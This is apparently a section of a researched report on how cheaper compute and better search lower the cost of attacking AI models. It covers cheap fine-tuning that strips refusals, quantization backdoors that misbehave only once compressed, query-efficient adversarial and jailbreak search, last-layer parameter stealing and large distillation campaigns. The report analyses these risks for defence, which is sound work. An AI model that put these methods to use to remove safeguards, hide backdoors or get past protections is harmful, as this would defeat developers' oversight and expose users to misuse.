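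Epoch AI cautions that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. Most of the small models' scores also came from Artificial Analysis, which tests full-precision versions, while the card can hold only compressed ones. But Epoch AI left out models that fit only partly in the card's memory, and including them would probably shorten the lag a little.

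With better hardware, an attacker can use larger open-weight models. Several sources estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. A stricter version required the open model's estimated score to be higher. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method, looking up when a public closed model first reached the open model's score. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* measured how long open models took to match each score a closed model had reached on 17 benchmarks. AISI and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page both give separate figures for cyber skills.

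| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---:|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Composite of many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| 2026 | *how far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | *how far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
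| December 2026 | Raschka | Composite of benchmarks | 3 months |

Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. These gaps grow between releases, so Kimi went from 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November to 93 days behind on 3 December.

The lag on private benchmarks is almost twice as long as on public ones. The LessWrong post suggests that developers of open models train towards the public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and faulty hosting could make the models look worse than they are. Epoch AI adds that leading developers do not always release their best models, so the true gap may be larger than public comparisons show.

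Open models also seem to lag further behind closed ones on long tasks. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short cyber exercises. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, though it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

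It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's newer figure for the cyber lag is an improvement for open models over the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. According to the LessWrong post, however, the gap across all its benchmarks was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

An attacker who accepts the lag may also pay much less. At the developers' list prices, one full run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the four on that exercise. A model several months behind can still be useful to an attacker. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per exploit.

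The best open-weight models are far too large for a gaming card, so their three-month lag doesn't apply to an attacker who has only one such card. But the models that fit are improving quickly. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the best model for a 128 GB MacBook Pro scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. Qwen3.6 27B, which needs only 15 GB for its parameters, scored 46. Osman (2026), who runs a company that works on local AI, forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a single 32 GB card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 within roughly 18 months.

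### Cheap retraining and the loss of refusals

Someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to teach it a law firm's house style. Changing every parameter takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the computer must also store how each parameter should move. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu and colleagues avoided most of this by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition to them. If W is a square table of parameters with d rows and d columns, the fine-tuned model uses

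W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 8,192 and r = 16, W holds 67 million parameters, while A and B together hold 262,144, or 256 times fewer. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers and colleagues stored the frozen part at 4 bits, which let them fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on a single 48 GB card.

Universities and small companies use efficient fine-tuning methods to adapt models they couldn't afford to train. The same methods make it cheap to remove refusals, which developers add in a late and relatively short stage of training. Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. A year later, in *Badllama 3*, Volkov did the same to a Llama 3 model of that size in 30 minutes on one chip, or about $1 at $2 an hour. Volkov credits better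 fine-tuning methods, so general efficiency research directly made this attack cheaper. These figures exclude the labour of preparing the first attempt. Removing refusals also doesn't give a model abilities it never had.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also concludes that basic techniques can remove refusals cheaply. It adds that whoever runs the model can switch off other safeguards, such as a second model that screens replies, and that a developer can't patch copies it no longer hosts.

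Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining, but AISI has seen only limited progress. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that small changes to the test could defeat safeguards that earlier studies had called durable. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because studies use different attacks, measures and assumptions about the attacker. It tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering, so that developers can compare defences before releasing a model.

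A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier defences had withstood. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. AISI considers the evidence early and says it remains unclear how precisely the method works in practice. Filtering may suit specialised knowledge better than hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

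### What small models are enough for

The lag matters less for harms that attackers can cause without the best model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, estimates the computing resources needed for several kinds of fraud and disinformation. Most of these harms affect people rather than AI systems, but an attacker might otherwise jailbreak a closed model to get help with them.

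Puri first analyzed more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the data are older than the paper. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks without making them more useful.

For the main estimate, Puri took past campaigns, such as a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit, and split each into the texts, images or recordings it required. Puri then measured the computation needed to generate them with models of under 30 billion parameters, and varied the assumptions to get a range. For every campaign, a single Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, or an Apple M2 Ultra could handle much of that range. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost "mere thousands of dollars"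 second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates.

These figures cover the cost of producing the material, not the chance that it works. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough for the campaigns. Some evidence suggests that they are persuasive enough. Puri cites a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which models as small as 7 billion parameters persuaded people on political issues better than a human control group did. A fraudster must still reach victims and collect the money, and a faster chip does little to help with either.

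Restricting chips enough to stop such campaigns would also stop legitimate work. Puri ran the same measurements on ordinary tasks, including spam detection and call transcription, and each needed more computation than any of the harmful campaigns.

### When compression changes how a model behaves

Developers usually test a model's safety at full precision, but many people run a compressed copy. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) tested whether the results carry over. Models compressed to 4 bits per parameter were about as trustworthy as the originals on measures that included harmful output, privacy and fairness, but trustworthiness fell significantly at 3 bits. Pruning, which deletes parameters, also reduced trustworthiness significantly, even when it removed only half of them.

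An attacker who already plans to remove the model's refusals gains little from this. The risk is greater for a company that compresses a model to save money and assumes that the published safety results still apply. The company can test the compressed model before using it and fine-tune it to restore lost safeguards. *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a method meant to restore them without making the model less useful.

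Compression also gives attackers a new way to hide bad behaviour. Rounding maps many models to the same compressed one. In the ordinary block above, the parameters 0.70, −0.28, −0.03 and 0.09 would also have become 7, −3, 0 and 1. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can use this to publish a model that behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves once a user compresses it. Its examples included a coding model that wrote insecure programs only after compression.

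A model-sharing site that tests only the full-precision version would miss such a model. The most direct defence is to test the compressed version, but one model can circulate in dozens of formats, and each needs its own test. Egashira and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the parameters before rounding can disrupt the hidden behaviour, because the parameters no longer round to the values the attacker chose.

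## How better search reduces the number and cost of attempts

Cheaper tokens and private hardware lower the price of each attempt, while better search reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. Better search therefore helps the attacker even against a closed model whose price never falls.

### Propose, test, keep

Most automated attacks are searches with a query limit. The software proposes an input, tests it on the target and keeps it if the result is better than before, repeating until it succeeds or reaches the limit. Choosing each new input based on earlier results can reduce the number of queries needed. Similarly, a baker looking for the best oven temperature will need fewer test loaves by noticing that the last three increases helped than by picking temperatures at random.

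For an attack on an image classifier, researchers usually write the problem like this:

find the image x′ that maximises L(f(x′), y), where no value in x′ differs from the original by more than ε

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The experiments below mostly set ε to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which keeps the picture close to the original.

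Engineers who adjust a wing's shape to reduce drag are solving the same kind of problem as attackers who adjust an image to mislead a classifier. A method that finds a good wing in fewer wind-tunnel tests may also find a misleading image in fewer queries, so general research on optimization carries over to attacks. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) surveys evolutionary-search attacks on classifiers, generative models and agents. Evolutionary search is a general method that creates new candidates from the best earlier ones. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) presents a general optimizer and uses attacks on image classifiers only as a test problem.

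### From 1,735 queries to 197

Researchers have measured the benefit of better search most carefully on image classifiers, because many researchers attacked the same one, Inception v3, under the same rules. They could see the classifier's scores but not its parameters, and each attack had up to 10,000 queries per image to cause any wrong answer.

An image for Inception v3 consists of 268,203 numbers. An attacker who tests how each one affects the score needs 268,204 queries for one step of the search. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) recounts that Chen and colleagues used this approach with some shortcuts in 2017 but still needed hundreds of thousands of queries.

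Natural evolution strategies (NES), a general optimization method, greatly reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. It tries random changes to the whole image at once and moves in the direction that helped on average. Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES is close to the best possible way to estimate this direction for an attacker who knows nothing about it in advance.

They then beat it with a method called Bandits, which uses two facts that attackers know in advance. Neighbouring pixels tend to affect the score in similar ways, and the best direction at one step is usually close to the best direction at the step before. The proof was correct, but it didn't establish a minimum number of attempts for attacks on real images, because it assumed that attackers know nothing in advance.

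Two more methods followed in 2019. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song) used a shortcut from 1978 for picking good items from a large set without testing them all again. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues) went back to random search, a method Rastrigin introduced in 1963 that makes a random change and keeps it if it helps.

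| Method | Failures | Average queries, successes only | Queries per success, failures included |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 4,588 |
| Bandits | 4.6% | 1,117 | 1,599 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 874 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 227 |

The papers report the first two columns of figures. Their averages leave out the images on which an attack failed, which flatters the weaker methods. An attacker pays for failures too, and the last column adds them, assuming that each failure used the full 10,000 queries:

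queries per success = average for successes + 10,000 × failures ÷ successes

The published average number of queries fell about ninefold between July 2018 and December 2019, or about twentyfold with failures included. These ratios are approximate because the papers used different test images and different copies of the classifier. But Bandits had similar averages in three of the papers (1,117, 1,030 and 957), so the differences in set-up can explain only a small part of the fall. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) also found that Square Attack far outperformed NES and Bandits.

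The gain came from both general optimization and knowledge of the target. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested parts of their method separately on another classifier, ResNet-50, where Bandits needed 727 queries. Random search, a general method from 1963, nearly halved that number to about 400 using plain random changes. Choosing changes to suit the way image classifiers process pictures cut it by another factor of five, to 73.

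General optimizers have kept improving, but their gains carry over unevenly to attacks. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, tested a method that moves a group of candidates towards its best members. Against Inception v3, the method needed 417 queries on average, compared with 1,388 for NES in the same set-up. With the same kind of changes as Square Attack, it needed 227, slightly more than Square Attack's 197. On the harder task of making the classifier give one particular wrong answer, the method needed 14,478 queries, compared with 10,164 for NES.

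### Shifting the search to the attacker's own models

An attacker can avoid most queries to the target by searching on a surrogate, a model that stands in for it. The attacker has the surrogate's parameters and can test inputs on it as often as their hardware allows. An input that fools the surrogate often fools the target too, especially if the two models learned from similar data.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, used up to twenty surrogate models at once and used the target's replies to adjust the weight given to each. The attack caused a wrong answer on more than 99% of images with one or two queries each, and a wrong answer chosen in advance on more than 90% with about three. Against Google's commercial Cloud Vision service, it succeeded on 91% of images with an average of 2.9 queries.

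These low query counts leave out much of the cost. Before each query, the attacker runs many calculations on up to twenty surrogate models and has to pay for the hardware. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that query counts also leave out the cost of training the surrogates, which *Superpixel Attack* (2025) describes as high. But Cai and colleagues avoided that cost by taking their surrogates from a public library of 56 image classifiers, which researchers had released for ordinary use.

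Surrogates also make an attack harder to notice. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested the stricter case in which the target returns only its chosen label, without scores. Starting the search from an input prepared on a surrogate cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half the images needed no more than 12 queries, about as many as an ordinary user might send, so a limit on queries per account would not have stopped those attacks. A limit could still help against the other half, which needed about 4,700 queries on average.

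### Success against computation

Query counts are less useful for comparing attacks on language models because one jailbreak may use a single short query per step, while another runs the target more than a hundred times to choose its next prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore counted the FLOPs used by the target and by the helper models, including the judge that grades each reply. They used the approximation introduced earlier, 2NL FLOPs for N parameters and L tokens. Calculating how changes to the input would affect the output adds roughly twice that many FLOPs.

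From these counts they drew a risk-compute curve for each model and attack. For each number of steps allowed, the curve shows the share of harmful requests that have succeeded (the risk) and the average computation spent per request so far. Suppose a tester tries to get a shop's chatbot to reveal four secret discount codes. Each attempt costs 5 TFLOPs (trillion FLOPs), and the tester stops trying for a code once the chatbot reveals it. One code comes out on the first attempt, another on the second and a third on the fourth:

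| Attempts allowed per code | Codes revealed | Average TFLOPs spent per code |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25% | 5.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 8.75 |
| 3 | 50% | 11.25 |
| 4 | 75% | 13.75 |

The "compute to 50% risk" is the average compute per request at which half the requests have succeeded, which is 8.75 TFLOPs in this case. Each success takes twice that, because the tester also used compute on codes that stayed secret.

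Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 200 harmful requests, allowed at most ten steps for each, and repeated every experiment ten times. They compared three classes of attack:

- **Gradient-guided search** uses the target's parameters to calculate which changes to the prompt look promising.
- **Iterative refinement** uses a helper model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal.
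- **Fixed templates** wrap the request in ready-made text and involve almost no search.

The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in TFLOPs, for nine of the models. The tenth was used only as a target for attacks prepared on a surrogate model.

| Model | Gradient-guided search | Iterative refinement | Fixed templates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
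| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 (8 billion), before later training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example replies | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, after training on checkable tasks | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
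| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

"Not reached" means that fewer than half the requests succeeded within ten steps. A longer search might have got there.

### Why larger models cost more to attack

From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the cost of gradient-guided search rose 20-fold, but the cost of fixed templates rose only 2.8-fold. A second set of 100 requests, which partly overlaps the first, gave almost the same ratios, 19.8 and 2.7.

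Much of the 20-fold rise comes from running a larger target model. The largest of the three models has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each token takes about 15 times as many FLOPs. The largest model was also harder to attack. Within ten steps, gradient-guided search succeeded on 73% of requests against it, compared with 99% against the smallest.

The 2.8-fold figure is low partly because a judge with 8 billion parameters runs after every attempt, whatever the target's size. Even ten replies of 320 tokens would take only 3.2 TFLOPs on the smallest model, so the judge must account for most of the 8.2 TFLOPs in the table. An attacker who read the replies themselves, or used a smaller judge, would avoid most of the judge's compute. The attack would then take less compute on every model, but the amount would rise more steeply with the target's size.

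Making gradient-guided search 20 times as expensive does little to protect the larger model, because attackers can choose the cheapest method that works. Fixed templates were the cheapest way to reach 50% risk on every model in the table, and they still succeeded on 94% of requests against the largest Qwen2.5 within ten steps.

### How further training changes the cost

Developers can also accidentally reduce the compute an attack needs while they improve a model. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after it had learned from example replies. Its developers then trained it on people's preferences between replies, and after that on tasks with checkable answers. Over these two stages, although the attack itself hadn't improved, the compute needed to reach 50% risk with fixed templates fell from 52.4 to 25.7 TFLOPs, and the success rate within ten steps rose from 50% to 90%. Ehghaghi and colleagues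 suggest that the preference data contained few adversarial prompts and that rewards for correct answers made careful refusals less of a priority.

Extra safety training on Qwen3 somewhat increased the compute needed for refinement and template attacks, but it raised the success rate of gradient-guided search from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this rise to training on harmful requests in natural language, whereas gradient-guided search often finds strings that no person would write. The extra training also protected some subjects more than others. Template attacks needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk for harassment as for cybercrime, so an average across subjects would hide where protection is weak.

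### The 15% ceiling on a small surrogate

A gradient-guided search needs the target's parameters, which a closed model's provider keeps secret. To imitate an attack on such a model, Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared prompts on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and sent them to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Searching on the small model took 20 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk, about a twenty-sixth of the compute needed for Tulu 3 after preference training.

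But only 15% of the requests succeeded on the larger model, and 6% in the second set of requests. The success rate levelled off after the first few steps, so further computation on the surrogate added almost no successes. For this attacker, cheaper computation would lower the cost of those successes but add few new ones.

Attacks on image classifiers went far beyond 15%, but with different set-ups. Cai and colleagues used up to twenty surrogates and adjusted the search based on the target's replies, while Ehghaghi and colleagues used one surrogate, a sixteenth the size of the target, and did not use the target's replies to adjust the search. The ceiling therefore applies to attacks with one small surrogate and no feedback from the target. A larger surrogate or feedback might raise it, but these experiments tested neither.

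### A third of a cent

Some of these FLOP counts sound large but cost almost nothing. The highest figure in the table is 521 TFLOPs per request. On a chip that achieves 100 TFLOPs per second and rents for $2 an hour, the sum is:

521 ÷ 100 = 5.2 seconds

5.2 ÷ 3,600 × $2 = $0.003

Each success costs twice that, or about $0.006, because only half the requests succeed. The 20-fold rise from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest adds about $0.002 per request.

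Real searches run less efficiently. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that a gradient-guided run over 200 requests took roughly 3 to 10 hours on one chip, depending on the size of the model, or 54 to 180 seconds per request. At $2 an hour, that is 3 to 10 cents per request. Their formula puts ten steps against an 8-billion-parameter model at up to about 3,000 TFLOPs, which would take 30 seconds at the assumed speed. The conversion to a third of a cent is therefore optimistic, but a realistic figure is still low.

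The harm from a small open-weight model is limited mainly by how little the model can do, not by the computation needed to attack it. If a new defence made the most expensive search in the table a thousand times as costly, that search would still cost only about $3 per request. Someone who holds the weights may not need to search at all, since retraining can remove a model's refusals for about a dollar.

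The number of failed attempts matters much more for the best closed models. FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is based entirely on failed attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no closed models and no model above 8 billion parameters, so their curves can't show how quickly the number of failed attempts grows as models and safeguards improve. They also left out attacks that adapt to a particular defence. They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks got past 12 defences more than 90% of the time, though the original studies of those defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

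### Savings that a FLOP count misses

Ehghaghi and colleagues chose FLOPs because the count is the same on any machine, so laboratories can compare their results. They argue that rankings in FLOPs also hold in dollars, up to the conversion factor for the hardware or contract.

This holds only if the factor is the same for each attack. It may differ, because tokens are far cheaper when a chip processes many prompts at once. Gradient-guided search tests many candidate prompts at each step, and a chip can process them together. Iterative refinement has to wait for each reply, so an attacker who works on one request at a time doesn't get that saving. The gap between the two methods could therefore be much smaller in dollars than in FLOPs.

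In the experiments, gradient-guided search was still the slowest method, at 3 to 10 hours per run. Refinement and templates both took half an hour to an hour, even though refinement needed up to three times as many FLOPs as templates to reach 50% risk.

FLOPs are also a poor guide to how costs change over the years, because the count misses the savings from faster memory and larger batches. The cost in dollars is a product of two factors:

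cost of computation = FLOPs needed × dollars per FLOP

Better search reduces the number of FLOPs an attack needs, while better serving and hardware lower the price per FLOP. If search researchers halve the number of FLOPs and engineers cut the price per FLOP to a third, the attack costs a sixth as much, but the FLOP count falls only by half. FLOP counts are therefore useful for comparing search methods at one point in time, but a forecast of costs also needs the price per FLOP, measured for the kind of work the attack does. For a closed target, the forecast uses the provider's price instead.

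### Automating the search for a better search

Someone has to design the search method and choose its settings, such as how large a change to try at each step. These choices can greatly affect the attack's results. When Moon and colleagues varied the settings of Bandits, its success rate and query count changed noticeably, while their own method, which has only one setting, was more stable. Automated tuning programs choose settings by running a method many times and using the results to pick which settings to try next. Machine-learning engineers use these programs to train ordinary models, and an attacker can use them unchanged.

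AI research agents go further by rewriting the search method itself instead of the input. They use the same loop of proposing, testing and keeping changes. The agent edits a program, runs it on a test with a fixed budget, reads the score and edits again. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used such a loop to find a new way to multiply matrices, and in 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, in which an agent improves the code that trains a small language model. Neither project involves attacks, but the loop works wherever a program can compute a score, and attack researchers already have such a score.

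The research agents in *Claudini* (2026) had access to the target models' weights. They mostly recombined published methods, and the resulting attacks outperformed more than thirty human-designed ones at equal compute.

Such agents could reduce the labour term in the cost identity. In the invented example of the shop's chatbot, labour made up $600 of the first attack's $700 cost.

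## How efficiency lowers the cost of copying a model

Someone can try to copy a closed model's parameters or its abilities. An exact copy of the parameters would respond to every prompt as the original does. A copy of the abilities only has to perform as well as the original on the tasks the copier cares about, and it can have entirely different parameters. Both kinds of copying take large numbers of queries, but general efficiency research has helped much more with copying abilities.

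### One layer for less than $20

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to recover precise parameters from commercial language models through ordinary paid access, though only those of the last layer. A language model condenses a prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and the last layer converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores far outnumber the entries in the hidden state, so they follow a pattern from which an attacker can work out the layer's parameters.

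With OpenAI's permission, the team attacked five of the company's models in early 2024:

| Model | Length of hidden state | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

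OpenAI confirmed all five lengths but asked the team to keep the two GPT-3.5 lengths secret. The table gives an estimate where the team chose not to recover the layer.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In a 65-billion-parameter Llama model that the team also tested, it has 8,192 × 32,000 parameters, about 0.4% of the total. The team recovered the layer only up to an unknown linear transformation, because the rest of the model could compensate for such a transformation and produce the same outputs. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover another layer and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered. Earlier attacks had copied whole networks, but only small ones of a simpler type.

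Carlini and colleagues counted the tokens an attack sends and receives, which determine the bill, and the queries it makes, which determine how long it takes because providers limit how many a customer can send in a given period. Recovering ada's last layer cost only $4 but took up to 20 million queries, or 4.6 days at an assumed limit of 3,000 queries per minute. For GPT-3.5, the estimate of up to 400 million queries comes to 93 days at the same limit. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the $8,000 bill for GPT-3.5 would fall to $800, but the attack would still take 93 days. An attacker can sometimes finish sooner by putting more tokens into each query, but this increases the bill.

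The attack relied on OpenAI and Google letting developers make chosen tokens more or less likely and see token probabilities. After the team warned the companies, both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Without the probabilities, the team's best method needs 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many. The team calculated that better search could at most halve this number. Finlayson and colleagues found the same flaw independently in 2024.

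### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, researchers call the copied model the teacher and the copy the student. The process has four steps:

1. Collect prompts that exercise the ability, such as 100,000 programming problems.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its replies.
3. Discard the poor replies, such as programs that fail their tests.
4. Train the student to make each token of the remaining replies more probable.

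For a prompt x and a reply made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training minimises

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

where p is the probability that the student gives each token. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3, so training mostly corrects the places where the student would have written something else.

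AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write exercises for it. The cost of a copy is roughly

(examples × tokens per example × price per token) + training + labour + access

Cheaper serving lowers the price per token if the provider passes the saving on. Better training methods reduce the number of examples needed to train a copy and the computation needed to learn from each one.

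DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, shows how these terms compare. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil it. Training takes roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so a student with 32 billion parameters would need

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

Training would take 533 hours on a chip that sustains 400 trillion FLOPs per second, which costs about $1,070 at $2 an hour. The 4 billion tokens of output would cost $60,000 at $15 per million. This copier would therefore save far more from cheaper outputs or from needing fewer examples than from cheaper training.

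The sum leaves out the student's own earlier training. DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI lists their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
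| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model still does well on MATH but does little better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four options. A cheap copy can therefore score close to the original on one test and far below it on another.

### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

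In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The attributions are Anthropic's own, based on IP addresses, data attached to the requests and other technical traces, and in some cases on reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Fortune's article on the accusation, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), included no reply from any of the three.

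The newer cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are mostly larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
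| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of distillation in a June letter to US lawmakers. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported on the letter (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

Exchange counts overstate the number of training examples. Anthropic says that over one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant in its own AI research. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own model's work, and kept at least some of them for training.

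### What 13 million exchanges cost

Anthropic has not published what the accused companies paid. The table below estimates the cost of a campaign of MiniMax's size, assuming 2,000 output tokens per exchange and ignoring input tokens. The last row uses Epoch AI's guess that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, all priced as output.

| Campaign | Tokens | At $15 per million | At $3 per million |
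|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 million exchanges | 26 billion | $390,000 | $78,000 |
| Half as many exchanges | 13 billion | $195,000 | $39,000 |
| Epoch AI's guess | 100 billion | $1,500,000 | $300,000 |

More efficient serving could cut a model's price to a fifth, but some buyers already get such a discount on the grey market. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Chinese users pay as much as 70% to 90% below official prices for Claude. Resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. Some resellers secretly substitute a cheaper model, so a copier who buys from them may train on the outputs of a different model from the one they meant to copy.

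Training a model independently costs far more. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million to train its V3 model, about 14 times the $390,000 in the example. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. In a September advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call the figure misleading because it excludes the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

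A copier still pays some of these costs. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more computation on experiments than on final training runs. Teaching a model to reason across many kinds of task also usually takes large-scale trial and error, so the developer has to build practice environments and run the training.

### How much copying explains

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computation. The evidence is thin. Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 reduced the computation needed by several times on GPQA but by orders of magnitude on MATH, so the size of the saving depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3 beat the best other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computation,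 which is roughly what many Chinese developers face.

Even a saving of that size would make the price of tokens almost irrelevant to a large company. Suppose a company would need $60 million of computation to reach some level of performance alone, and distillation cuts that to $20 million. The $390,000 spent on outputs is about 1% of the saving, and at five times the price it would be about 5%. But for a university group or a criminal gang, a fall from $60,000 to $12,000 for 4 billion tokens could determine whether they try at all. Epoch AI also expects copying to save proportionally more when the copier wants only a narrow skill.

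The American agencies go much further than Epoch AI. In their advisory, they name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They say the companies also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and accused the United States of a double standard. Lichtenberg recounts that Western critics made a similar complaint in February, pointing to Anthropic's own data collection, including the downloaded books over which it settled with authors for $1.5 billion. These replies concern whether copying is fair and leave open how much the Chinese companies gained from it.

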